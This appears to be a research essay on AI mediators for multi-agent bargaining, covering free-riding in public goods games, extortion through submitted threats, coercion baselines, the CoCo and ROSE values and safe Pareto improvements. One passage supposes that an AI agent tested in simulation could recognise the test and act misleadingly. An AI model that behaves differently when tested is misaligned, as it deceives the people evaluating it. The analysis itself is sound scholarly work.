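The mediator in Cleanup did not follow the rule exactly. If both agents delegated, it played a pair of policies that the researchers had trained beforehand to maximise total reward, without checking whether each agent got at least as much as it would have by playing its own policy. The average and minimum rewards were both much higher than without a mediator, so both agents probably gained, but that is weaker than a check on each agent.

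McAleer and colleagues report these outcomes only in charts, except for the delegation rates in Cleanup. We can be fairly confident about which mediator did better in these simulations, but not about the exact margins. The charts for the first three settings show averages or totals for the whole population, which would hide a loss to a particular agent.

### Why a third party may stay out

Proposition 1 doesn't extend to three parties. Suppose three labs each have 1 unit of computing time, which they can keep or contribute to a joint project. The project turns each unit into 1.8 units of benefit, which all three labs share equally, whether or not they contributed. A lab gets back only 0.6 from its own contribution, so without a mediator all three keep their unit and each get a payoff of 1.

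Now add a Pareto Mediator, and suppose each lab submits Keep.

| Labs that delegate | Payoff to each lab that delegates | Payoff to each lab that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Three | 1.8 | – |

If two labs delegate, the mediator contributes both of their units. The project produces 3.6, and every lab gets 1.2. The third lab also keeps its own unit, so it gets 2.2 in total. It would get only 1.8 by joining, so it stays out. The other two have no reason to leave, because the mediator does nothing when only one lab delegates, and everyone would go back to 1.

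The mediator has kept its guarantee that each of the three labs gets at least 1, which is what it would have got if everyone had played their submitted actions. But the third lab is comparing 1.8 with what it would get by staying out while the other two cooperate anyway. This can't happen with two parties, because the mediator does nothing unless both delegate.

Everyone is still better off than without the mediator. The total is 4.6, compared with 3 if nobody contributes and 5.4 if everybody does. But each lab would prefer to be the one that stays out, so each has a reason to announce early that it will never join. If all three did this and kept their word, each would be back at 1.

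The third lab can free-ride only because the other two gain by cooperating without it. With a multiplier of 1.4, two contributing labs would get about 0.93 each, less than the 1 they would get if nobody contributed, so the mediator would contribute nothing until the third lab joined. The third lab would join, because it would get 1.4 by joining and 1 by staying out. *CoopEval* uses a multiplier of 1.5 in its three-player version, at which two contributors only break even.

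Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson identified the general problem well before anyone proposed the Pareto Mediator. According to the Coase theorem, people who can make and enforce voluntary agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) argued that an agreement is fully voluntary only if people can also decide whether to take part in the bargaining. They modelled this as a two-stage game in which people first decide separately whether to participate, and then only the participants bargain.

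In their simple model of a public good, the outcomes ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs could upset the efficient equilibrium. The Pareto Mediator has much the same structure, since parties first decide separately whether to delegate, and the mediator then finds the best outcome for those who did. Even if the mediator does this perfectly, it doesn't solve a problem that arises when parties decide whether to delegate.

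People may free-ride less than this theory predicts. In Hong and Lim's (2016) experiment on the two-stage game, the outcome fell short of full efficiency, but voluntary participation reduced efficiency less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly in larger groups. AI agents might not show the same restraint, especially if their developers had trained them to maximise their own payoff.

The mediator can discourage free-riding by doing less for the players who delegate when others do not. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests this in a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2. The researchers first trained a "naive" mediator to maximise the total payoff of those who delegate. As the theory predicts, two agents delegated and the third free-rode on them.

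The researchers then trained a "constrained" mediator, which also had to make joining at least as attractive as staying out. In theory, its best policy is to contribute for certain if all three agents delegate, but only 75% of the time if two do. If the other two delegate, an agent that stays out then expects to gain 1 over keeping its unit with no project, the same as it would gain by joining. In training, the constrained mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time when two agents delegated. Agents delegated 92% of the time, up from 66%, and their reward rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

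The difference was larger with ten agents, where the naive mediator's reward was close to 0 and the constrained mediator's was 0.83. With a multiplier of 2, at least six of the ten must contribute for the contributors to gain. Agents that are still experimenting may rarely form a group that large.

In the example of the three labs, the same approach means that when only two labs delegate, the mediator has them contribute two-thirds of the time. The outsider then expects 1.8, the same as it would get by joining, while each of the two that delegated expects about 1.13 instead of 1.2. If the mediator makes one random draw for both labs, so that either both contribute or neither does, each gets 1.2 or 1 and never falls below its baseline. But this mediator no longer does the best it can for the labs that delegate, because it has to give up some of their gains to make it attractive for all three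 to delegate.

### How a submitted threat moves the baseline

The 2021 paper has no example like the Extortion game, but its rule is explicit enough to apply to it by hand. Without a mediator, Row's threat to attack is not credible. The table shows what happens when both parties can delegate.

| | Column keeps | Column pays | Column delegates, submits Keep | Column delegates, submits Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
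| **Row: Peace** | 3, 3 | 6, 1 | 3, 3 | 6, 1 |
| **Row: Attack** | 2, −5 | 5, −7 | 2, −5 | 5, −7 |
| **Row delegates, submits Peace** | 3, 3 | 6, 1 | 3, 3 | 6, 1 |
| **Row delegates, submits Attack** | 2, −5 | 5, −7 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |

The mediator changes only the last two cells of the bottom row, where Row submits Attack. If Row submits Peace, the mediator changes nothing, because any outcome that is better for one party is worse for the other.

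Suppose both delegate, Row submits Attack and Column submits Keep. The baseline is (2, −5). Peace and Keep, which gives (3, 3), and Peace and Pay, which gives (6, 1), are both Pareto improvements on it. Their total payoffs are 6 and 7, so the mediator chooses Peace and Pay, and Row gets the payment without having to attack.

This is an equilibrium if neither party can gain by changing only its own choice. Column can't. If it keeps its resources without delegating, the mediator does nothing and Row's submitted attack goes ahead, leaving Column with −5. If it pays without delegating, it gets −7. If it delegates and submits Pay, it still gets 1.

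Row currently gets 6. It would get 3 by submitting Peace, whether or not it delegated, and 2 by attacking without delegating. So Row can't gain by switching either, and this is an equilibrium.

If both parties delegate, with Row submitting Peace and Column submitting Keep, the result is not an equilibrium, because Row could submit Attack instead and get 6 rather than 3. Column can still get 3 in an equilibrium where it keeps its resources and doesn't delegate, while Row chooses Peace. But delegating and submitting Keep is never worse for Column than any other option, and it is much better if Row submits Attack. If Row expects Column to delegate for this reason, Row will submit Attack.

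Row doesn't need to be sure that Column will delegate. Let q be the probability that Column delegates, and suppose Column submits Keep when it delegates. Row's expected payoff is 6q + 2(1 − q) from delegating with Attack and 3 from submitting Peace, so Attack is better whenever q is above 1/4. In the equilibrium where both delegate, Row loses nothing by making the threat, because the mediator always replaces the attack with something better.

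Neither proposition rules this out. Proposition 1 is true because Column does better by delegating than by playing Keep alone against an attack. Proposition 2 is true because the total rises from 6 to 7. The mediator has also kept its promise, since Column gets 1, which is more than its baseline of −5. But Column would have had 3 without the mediator, so it is 2 worse off.

The result is the same as under the Punishing Mediator, but here the threat comes from Row's submission. The Pareto Mediator has no instruction to attack Column for staying out, whereas the Punishing Mediator's designer programmed it to do so.

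The threat is credible only because submissions are binding. If Column stays out, the mediator plays the attack that Row submitted, and Row has no chance to reconsider. If Row could choose again after seeing that Column hadn't delegated, it would choose Peace, and Column would get 3. But Proposition 1 also depends on binding submissions. Without them, delegating would no longer be safe for Column, because it could end up with 1 when it could have had 3 by staying out.

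### When a threat pays

More generally, suppose the parties would reach outcome x without threats, and Row prefers y, which is worse for Column. If both delegate, a threat can move them from x to y under three conditions. The threat must lower Column's baseline to u_Column(y) or below, since otherwise the mediator would rule y out. Row's baseline must be no higher than u_Row(y). And y must have the highest total payoff of all the outcomes that meet the constraints.

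In the Extortion game, Row only needs to bring Column's baseline down to 1. If the attack left Column with 1.5, the mediator would choose Peace and Keep. The actual attack leaves Column with −5, which is far lower than Row needs. A harsher attack would not increase the payment, because Column has only one payment to make.

Maximising the total does block some extortion. The payment lowers Column's payoff by 2 and raises Row's by 3, so it raises the total. If it lowered Column's payoff by 4 instead, Peace and Pay would have a total of 5, and the mediator would choose Peace and Keep even if Row submitted Attack. The mediator therefore enforces a threat only when the victim has something worth more to the party making the threat than to the victim. If the payment were worth the same to both, the totals would tie, and the outcome would depend on how the mediator breaks ties. A transfer of money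 is often close to this case, and McAleer and colleagues leave such transfers to future work.

The designer could have the mediator maximise the payoff of whichever party is worse off, instead of the sum of the payoffs. From the baseline of (2, −5), it would then choose Peace and Keep, where the lower payoff is 3, over Peace and Pay, where it is 1, so Row would gain nothing from its threat.

But this protection depends on how the mediator measures payoffs. Adding 10 to all of Column's payoffs doesn't change Column's preferences, but Peace and Keep becomes (3, 13) and Peace and Pay becomes (6, 11), so Row is the worse-off party in both. The mediator would then choose Peace and Pay, and Row's threat would work again. A party's payoffs have no natural zero point, so a rule like this needs a further argument for comparing one party's payoffs with another's.

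The Nash bargaining solution avoids this problem because it depends only on each party's gain over the baseline, and it maximises the product of those gains. But the threat still works. From a baseline of (2, −5), Peace and Keep has a product of 1 × 8 = 8, while Peace and Pay has a product of 4 × 6 = 24, so the solution selects Peace and Pay.

John Nash studied a game with this structure in 1953. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes how each player chooses a fallback, which is what it will do if there is no agreement, and then receives the bargaining solution computed from those choices. In equilibrium, no player can improve its bargaining outcome by choosing a different fallback. Players therefore judge a fallback by the agreement it leads to, even if they would hate to carry out the fallback itself. Submitting an action to the Pareto Mediator can work in the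 same way.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor points out that an opponent chooses a fallback of this kind only because it knows the other side will give in. A mediator that announces its rule in advance gives the opponent this knowledge. Before submitting anything, Row can work out that Attack will lead to (6, 1) if Column delegates.

Row doesn't need to understand that it is making a threat. A simple learner of the kind used in the 2021 simulations could try Attack at random, get a payoff of 6 when Column delegated, and repeat it. Those simulations would probably not have revealed the problem. In the random games, a threat that raised one agent's payoff by more than it lowered another's would have appeared in the charts only as a higher average. In Cleanup, the mediator played the same pair of policies whatever the agents would have done on their own, so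 there was no baseline for an agent to shift with a threat.

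## When a mediator should refuse coerced terms

Row can extort a payment through the Pareto Mediator because Row's own submission helps set the baseline. A mediator could instead work out the baseline itself and refuse any agreement that leaves a party below it, but this stops the extortion only if Row's threat can't move the baseline.

### Three baselines for the Extortion game

A mediator that uses the parties' security levels as its baseline can approve coerced terms. Row's security level is 3, because it can always choose Peace, but Column's is only −5. Compared with (3, −5), Peace and Pay gives Row 3 more and Column 6 more, so it counts as a Pareto improvement. Row doesn't have to make a threat, because this baseline already assumes the worst about what Row will do.

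| Baseline | Row | Column | Is Peace and Pay, at (6, 1), an improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted actions, if Row submits Attack | 2 | −5 | Yes |
| Security levels | 3 | −5 | Yes |
| Equilibrium of the base game | 3 | 3 | No, Column loses 2 |

The base game's equilibrium blocks the extortion. Announcing an attack doesn't change this baseline, because attacking always leaves Row worse off than Peace.

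But suppose attacking raised Row's payoff by 1 instead of lowering it, perhaps because Row could steal something. The equilibrium would then be Attack and Keep, at (4, −5), and both players would do better with Peace and Pay. The mediator would approve the payment, and Column would indeed be better off paying than being attacked. Most of us would still call this a protection racket. We can use the equilibrium to predict that Row will attack, but not to decide whether Row has any right to.

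### Bargaining solutions that reward threats

Much of classic bargaining theory deliberately lets threats set the baseline. In a passage quoted in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguish fixed threats, where the situation itself determines what happens without an agreement, from variable threats, where each party can choose among several ways to retaliate and commit to one. A mediator that refuses coerced terms tries to turn variable threats into fixed ones.

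The variable kind goes back to Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. If Row threatens Attack and Column threatens Keep, the Nash bargaining solution picks Peace and Pay, at (6, 1), as in the last section. Letting the parties randomise doesn't change this. If they agree on Peace and choose Pay with probability t, the product of their gains is

(1 + 3t)(8 − 2t),

which keeps rising until t reaches 1. No available outcome gives Row more than 6, and Column can't improve its position by threatening Pay instead of Keep, so these threats are an equilibrium. Row doesn't even need to threaten a certain attack. A commitment to attack with probability 6/11, or about 55%, leads to the same result.

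Economists have had reasons to like this solution. Osborne and Pitchik, in *Profit-sharing in a collusive industry*, point out that it selects a single outcome, whereas theories in which firms punish each other for cheating usually allow a wide range. They also note that it lacks a well-formulated analysis of how the parties would reach that outcome. For example, it doesn't explain why anyone would carry out a threat that hurts them. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend the reasoning to parties that meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game. So we can't assume that parties will stop making such threats as they get to know each other.

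If the parties can also make side payments, Column does even worse. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that the solutions of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Selten then all coincide. The common answer is the cooperative-competitive value, the same CoCo value that gave Row 7 and Column 0 when we split the gain over the fallback equally. Kalai and Kalai compute it by splitting the game in two, which separates what the parties gain by cooperating from what Row gains by its threat. If A and B are the tables of Row's and Column's payoffs, then

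(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The first part is a team game in which both parties get the average of their payoffs. The second is a zero-sum game in which each party gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. The CoCo value adds the highest payoff in the team game to the minimax value of the zero-sum game. The two parts of the Extortion game are as follows.

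| | Average payoff if Column keeps | Average payoff if Column pays | Half of Row's lead if Column keeps | Half of Row's lead if Column pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: Peace** | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| **Row: Attack** | −1.5 | −1 | 3.5 | 6 |

Peace and Pay gives the best average, 3.5. In the zero-sum game, Row attacks and Column keeps its resources, which is worth 3.5 to Row. Row therefore gets 3.5 + 3.5 = 7 and Column gets 3.5 − 3.5 = 0. To reach these payoffs, Column pays as before and then transfers another 1 to Row.

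The CoCo value gives sensible answers when nobody has a harmful threat to make. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors can each go to a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. One earns $3 per customer and the other earns $1. If they don't cooperate, both go to the beach, split the customers, and earn $300 and $100. If the less profitable vendor went to the airport instead, they would earn $680 in total. The CoCo value splits this into $440 and $240, so each gains $140. The vendors' fallback is also the game's equilibrium, so neither has distorted it to pressure the other.

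In the Extortion game, the fallback differs from the equilibrium. If Row couldn't attack, the CoCo value would be 3.5 for each party. The ability to attack raises Row's value by 3.5, which is half the difference between what Column loses in an attack (8) and what Row loses (1). If Column lost 16 instead of 8, Row would get 11 and Column −4. A party that expects to bargain this way therefore has an incentive to arm before mediation starts.

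Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies five conditions, one of which is that giving a party an extra option can't lower its value. They consider this natural for an arbitrator, who shouldn't punish people for revealing what they can do. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor says this is the condition to drop. Someone who meets a driver whose car has no steering wheel will sensibly swerve. If the driver gains the ability to swerve, others can fairly demand that he swerve some of the time, so he may end up worse off. Similarly, Column might pay a Row that could only attack, but it doesn't follow that Column should pay a Row that could choose Peace.

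### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed a replacement called the ROSE value, for "random-order surplus extraction". It also assumes side payments. Suppose Row commits to an action first, and Column will respond in whatever way is best for itself. Row can pay Column to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead, and needs to pay only enough to match what Column would otherwise have got. The most that Row can extract is

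E_Row = max over a of [max over b of (u_Row(a, b) + u_Column(a, b)) − max over b of u_Column(a, b)],

where a is Row's action and b is Column's. E_Column is the same calculation with the roles reversed. Whoever moves first gets the amount it can extract, and the other party gets whatever remains of T, the highest total payoff in the game. Averaging over the two orders gives

Row's value = (T + E_Row − E_Column)/2,
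Column's value = (T + E_Column − E_Row)/2.

In the Extortion game, T is 7. If Row moves first with Peace, the best total is 7 and Column could get 3 by keeping its resources, so Row can extract 4. If Row attacks, the best total falls to −2 and the amount Row must leave Column falls to −5, so Row can extract only 3. Column can extract 3 by keeping its resources and 1 by handing them over. With E_Row = 4 and E_Column = 3, the ROSE value is (4, 3). Column hands over the computing time and Row gives Column 2 in return. Column gets the same as it would without a deal and Row is 1 better off, so this agreement would pass a Pareto test with the base game's equilibrium as the baseline.

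The ability to attack gains Row nothing here, and Diffractor proves a general version of this result. Suppose every party has buttons that each destroy some of another party's payoff, up to some limit. Pressing a button doesn't reduce the presser's own payoff, and it can be done alongside any other action. Adding these buttons doesn't change the ROSE value, however many parties there are and however powerful the buttons are. Under the ROSE value, no party ever gets less than its security level.

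The proof relies on the buttons being unconditional, meaning that they do the same harm whatever the victim does. Row's attack is also unconditional, since it lowers Column's payoff by 8 whether or not Column gives up its resources. If Row also has a third action, which attacks only if Column keeps its resources, Column's best response is to give them up and get 1, so Row can extract 7 − 1 = 6. E_Column is still 3, and the ROSE value becomes (5, 2).

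Diffractor acknowledges this weakness and calls the solution threat-resistant, not threat-proof. Row can still gain from a conditional threat, but the size of the gain depends on how much Row wants the concession, not on how badly Row can hurt Column. An attack ten times as harmful would still leave the parties at (5, 2). Diffractor isn't sure this is the right solution and has no argument deriving it from more basic assumptions about how agents behave.

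A mediator using the ROSE value would therefore still need a separate test for coercion. With (3, 3) as the baseline, it should refuse (5, 2) and could accept (4, 3). The ROSE value is more useful for dividing what is left after the mediator rules out outcomes that only a threat could produce.

### Threats and offers

Philosophers have long used a baseline to tell threats from offers. An offer proposes to leave someone better off than the baseline if they accept. In a 1969 essay, Robert Nozick took the baseline to be the normal and expected course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, yet is only making a poorer offer.

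"Expected" can mean what we predict will happen or what we think ought to happen. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what we predict would otherwise happen, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick suggested that when the two differ, we might use whichever the recipient prefers. This would fix the case in which attacking is profitable, because we predict that Column will get −5 but think it ought to get 3, and Column would prefer 3.

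In his 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer defended a baseline that depends on what the parties owe each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he also thought that several baselines were useful, and that the right one depends on why we want to know whether someone was coerced. A mediator asks only to decide whether to carry out an agreement, so it doesn't need to settle whether Column is to blame for paying or whether Row deserves punishment.

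The encyclopedia's notes also describe a case in which Smith's television watching bothers Jones, and Smith proposes to change his habits for a fee. One philosopher accepts that his theory counts this as coercion. A mediator that used the predicted baseline would allow the deal, since Smith likes television and would watch it anyway. It would refuse if Smith had bought the television only to be paid to switch it off. This seems like the right distinction, though the mediator would have to know why Smith bought the television.

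### How law treats coerced agreements

Courts face a similar question when someone wants to escape a contract they signed under pressure. Wertheimer devoted the first half of his book to how American courts have handled such cases. Under American law, a person can generally cancel a contract for duress if an improper threat induced them to agree and left them with no reasonable alternative. Column has no reasonable alternative to paying if Row is committed to attacking. Courts decide separately whether the threat is improper by looking at what the person making it had a right to do.

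A comparable rule applies to states. Under Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by coercing the state's representative. For AI agents, the nearest parallel would be a threat or an attack aimed at the agent rather than the firm it works for. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter.

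Article 52 covers only unlawful force. The United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties' *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion* also condemns other kinds of pressure, but it doesn't void treaties obtained that way. Before the First World War, a victor could impose a valid treaty by force. States came to reject this after the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 and the UN Charter. So states had to agree on the moral baseline in Article 52, and they did so for military force long after they had begun making treaties.

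A court usually hears a duress case after the danger has passed, so it can cancel the contract without exposing the victim to the original threat. It generally lets the victim choose whether to cancel. A mediator has to decide while Row can still attack, and if it refuses, Column can no longer pay Row through the mediator.

### A rule the mediator can check

The equilibrium baseline deals with threats that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out, and a legal or moral baseline deals with harmful acts that would benefit whoever commits them. A mediator could combine the two baselines in three steps.

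1. Work out what each party would do if no agreement were possible. This is the base game's equilibrium, b.
2. Check whether b includes any act on a list that the parties accepted when they joined, such as theft or an attack on another party's computers. If it does, remove that option from the game and work out b again.
3. Refuse any agreement x for which u_i(x) < u_i(b) for some party i, even if that party consents.

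In the original Extortion game, step 1 gives a baseline of (3, 3), and the mediator refuses Peace and Pay. When attacking is profitable, step 1 gives (4, −5), but step 2 removes Attack, which returns the baseline to (3, 3), and the mediator again refuses. Step 3 has to override Column's consent because Column will agree to pay whenever it believes the threat.

The hard part is finding out what Row would do if no agreement were possible. Row's own account is weak evidence, since Row gains if the mediator believes that it would attack anyway. Row's behaviour before anyone discussed a payment is better evidence. The mediator could look at whether Row has carried out such attacks when nobody could pay to stop them, what Row would lose by attacking, and whether its plans predate its demands. If Row is an AI agent, the mediator might run a copy of it in a simulation where payment is impossible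 and see whether it attacks, although an agent that recognised the test could attack to mislead the mediator.

Row should bear the burden of proof, because Row is the one asking the mediator to accept that Column would otherwise be worse off than it is now. Row also knows its own costs and plans best. This rule gives Column some room to claim falsely that an ordinary offer is a threat, but Column would gain little by doing so, because the mediator would refuse the agreement and Column would lose whatever it stood to gain from it.

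An uncertain mediator that used expected payoffs would reward Row for looking reckless. Suppose it thinks there is a probability r that Row would attack even if Column couldn't pay. Column's expected payoff without a deal is then 3 − 8r, which is less than 1 if r is above 25%, so the mediator would carry out the payment. If the attack did 80 of harm instead of 8, r would only have to be above 2.5%, so the worse Row's threat was, the less believable it would have to be.

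A fixed standard of proof avoids this. The mediator would leave Column's baseline at 3 unless it had strong evidence that Row would lawfully do the harmful thing anyway, and the standard would be the same however severe the harm. This test would reject some agreements that would have helped both parties.

If an agreement has many terms and only one looks coerced, the mediator could offer to carry out the rest. The Vienna Convention is stricter: Article 44 doesn't allow states to save the other provisions of a treaty obtained by coercion under Article 51 or 52. This makes some sense, because the coercing party can recover the value of a dropped term through another term, for instance by charging too much for something harmless. The mediator should at least repeat the whole test on the reduced agreement, and refuse it if the threat still influences it.

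### What refusal costs

Suppose Row really has bound itself to attack unless Column pays. If the mediator carries out the payment, the parties get (6, 1). If it refuses and Column can't pay any other way, they get (2, −5). Refusal leaves Row worse off by 4 and Column by 6, so both will want the mediator to make an exception.

The argument for refusing depends on how refusal affects Row's choice whether to commit to attacking. If Row knows that the mediator will refuse and that Column has no other way to pay, Row gets 2 by committing to attack and 3 by staying peaceful. Row therefore has no reason to commit, and Column keeps its 3.

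But Column may find another way to pay. If it does so with probability q, Row faces the same odds as when it wasn't sure that Column would delegate. Row gains by committing if 2 + 4q is more than 3, so refusal deters Row only if q is at most 1/4. Another mediator that applied only a simple Pareto test would carry out the payment, so a mediator that refuses coerced terms may not deter anyone if such alternatives are available.

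More generally, if Row loses c by attacking and gains g from the payment, it benefits on average from committing to the threat when q is above c/(c + g). Here c is 1 and g is 3. If Row lost only 0.1 by attacking, a 4% chance of payment would be enough. Refusal works best when Row would lose a lot by attacking, and attacks by software can involve little loss. Refusal also works less well against a Row that deals with many Columns, because carrying out one threat makes the next more credible, which offsets part of Row's loss.

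Refusing coerced terms benefits potential victims as a group only if few enough Rows attack anyway. Suppose every Row makes the threat if the mediator approves such payments, so every Column gets 1. If the mediator refuses them, a fraction f of Rows commit anyway and attack, while the rest stay peaceful. Columns then get 3 − 8f on average, which is better than 1 if f is less than 1/4. If an attack did 80 of harm instead of 8, f would have to be less than 1/40.

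This is a serious problem for threats of catastrophe, where even a small failure of deterrence can outweigh everything refusal gains. An exception for very large harms wouldn't solve it, because it would reward Row for making its threat large enough to qualify. An exception for commitments made before the mediator announced its rule is easier to defend, because the rule couldn't have deterred them. But the mediator would have to verify the date, and anyone who heard the rule was coming would have a reason to commit before it was announced. Surrogate goals aim to reduce the damage when deterrence fails by directing threats at something less valuable.

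### When the parties dispute the baseline

All of this assumes the mediator can tell what belongs to whom. Suppose Row claims that Column stole the computing time last month. In Row's view, Pay returns stolen property and the proper baseline is (6, 1), while Column thinks the baseline is still (3, 3). Using (3, 3) would protect a thief if Row were right, and using (6, 1) would help a robber if Column were right. Checking for Pareto improvements can't settle this, because the dispute is about which baseline to measure them from.

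A strike raises the same problem without any theft. Suppose a firm and its workers each get 3 at the current wage. A strike would leave the firm with −1 and the workers with 1, and a pay rise would give the firm 2 and the workers 4. Striking lowers the workers' own payoff by 2, just as attacking lowers Row's. If the current wage is the baseline, the strike therefore looks just like Row's attack, and the mediator would refuse the pay rise because it leaves the firm 1 worse off. But if the old contract has expired and nobody has to work without a new one, the baseline is (−1, 1). Both the old wage and the higher one are then improvements, and the parties can bargain over which to choose. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the right baseline depends on whether the firm was entitled to the workers' labour at the old wage.

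The workers' side can also object. Nozick denied that employers coerce workers whose only alternative to a bad job is starvation, because the employers act within their rights. *Coercive wage offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) challenges his assumption that coercion is an essentially moral concept. If Zimmerman is right, a mediator that looks only at rights could miss coercion that doesn't violate them. States can disagree about economic sanctions in a similar way. One government may describe them as a decision about whom to trade with, and the other as an attack on its economy.

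One response is to narrow the rule so that the mediator refuses only agreements obtained through acts that nearly everyone condemns, much as Article 52 covers force but not economic pressure. The mediator would rely mostly on the list in step 2 and let parties withdraw their own labour or trade unless a contract obliges them to provide it. It would then treat Row's attack on Column's servers as coercion, but not strikes or sanctions. It would also allow a dominant supplier to extract harsh terms from a customer that had no other supplier.

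The parties could instead bargain over the baseline first. A reader of Diffractor's post suggested repeating this until the remaining disagreement was small enough for one side to give way. But a bargain over the baseline needs its own baseline, and the reader acknowledged that the process might never end. Row could also use the threat of an attack in any round.

A more cautious mediator could carry out only agreements that leave each party at least as well off as under every baseline supported by reasonable evidence. In the dispute over the computing time, Row would need 6 and Column would need 3, but together they can get at most 7, even with side payments, so the mediator would do nothing. This standard also gives each party a reason to invent claims, because a larger claim raises the minimum it must receive under any agreement. The mediator would therefore have to require evidence from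 before the negotiation, as it does for threats.

The parties can still cooperate elsewhere if the mediator does nothing about the disputed item. If Row and Column could also make the dataset swap from the prisoner's dilemma, their total payoff would rise by 2, the gap between 9 and 7. They could use the whole gain to settle the dispute, with Column handing over the computing time and Row paying Column 1. Or the mediator could carry out only the swap and leave the computing time to a court.

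## Improving how parties bargain without choosing the split

A mediator that proposes a single deal can favour one party even when nobody disputes who owns what. Suppose Row and Column are playing Chicken over a block of computing time. Each can dare, by insisting on most of it, or swerve, by settling for less.

| | Column dares | Column swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Row dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Row swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

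A mediator's proposal that both swerve and get 3 each looks fair, but it leaves Row 2 worse off if Row would otherwise have dared and Column would have swerved. No outcome has a total above 6, so if Row and Column each sincerely expect to get 5, no deal can satisfy both. Each also has a reason to claim that it expects 5 even if it doesn't. The equilibrium baseline from the last section doesn't settle the dispute, because (5, 1) and (1, 5) are both equilibria. Formulas for a fair split also give different answers, as the CoCo and ROSE values did in the Extortion game.

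A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. An ordinary Pareto improvement has to beat only one baseline. If P is the set of strategy pairs the parties might have used, and f is the change, a safe Pareto improvement requires

u_i(f(p)) ≥ u_i(p) for every party i and every p in P.

Mutual swerving is better for both than mutual daring, but it fails this test because it is worse for Row than (5, 1). Now suppose the mediator could make a clash less harmful, so that mutual daring gave each party −5 instead of −9, and both parties dared as often as before. Neither could lose from this change, and both would gain if they clashed. The mediator wouldn't have to decide who should swerve. The difficulty is keeping the parties' behaviour the same when a clash harms them less.

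### The Demand Game

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country lets a representative decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. If both countries raise armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. If neither has an army, rival demands don't lead to war. But a country with an army can invade one without, so raising an army is a dominant strategy. Both countries therefore arm, and their remaining choice of whether to demand the desert resembles Chicken.

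If the countries only agreed not to raise armies, a clash would be less harmful, so each representative might demand the desert more often. To avoid this, Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that each country tell its representative not to raise an army and to value each outcome as if both countries had armies. With the Chicken payoffs above, a representative would treat a standoff between two unarmed countries as a loss of 9, the same as a war.

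The representatives then face the same decision as before, so they should make the same demands. If only one of them would have demanded the desert, that country still gets it. If both would have, the result is a standoff instead of a war. The countries can agree to this without knowing or agreeing on who would have backed down.

This argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that representatives never play strictly dominated actions, so removing those actions doesn't change the outcome. The second is that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each party's payoffs. Let Π(G) be the outcome that the representatives reach in game G, whatever it is. A new game G′ is then a safe Pareto improvement on G if

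u_i(Π(G′)) ≥ u_i(Π(G)) for every party i, with certainty,

where u_i measures what the countries themselves care about, not what they told their representatives to care about. Nobody has to assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

The result compares the new instructions only with the default of telling representatives to play the original game. As the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, it doesn't explain why a party would choose the new instructions over some third option. For example, Aliceland might prefer to order its representative to demand the desert no matter what.

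### Token games

Bobbesia may find it hard to check that Aliceland's representative treats a standoff as a war. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Nathaniel Sauerberg and Caspar Oesterheld use commitments that others can verify afterwards. Each party first commits to a real action for every combination of moves in a token game. Each then writes down a symbolic move, which means nothing by itself, and both reveal their moves at once.

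*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. It adds a third action for Column, Concede, which gives Row 8 and Column 0. Column would never choose Concede, because swerving always gives Column more. But the total payoff of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, so both parties can gain if Row pays Column afterwards.

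| Tokens (Row, Column) | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What the parties actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Column concedes and Row pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Column concedes and Row pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Column concedes and Row pays 4 |

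Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change which choice is best for a party, so a party that would have dared in Chicken should play the Dare token. If both parties play the tokens that match what they would have done in Chicken, neither is worse off in any row of the table. A mediator could collect the tokens, reveal them together and carry out the actions and payments.

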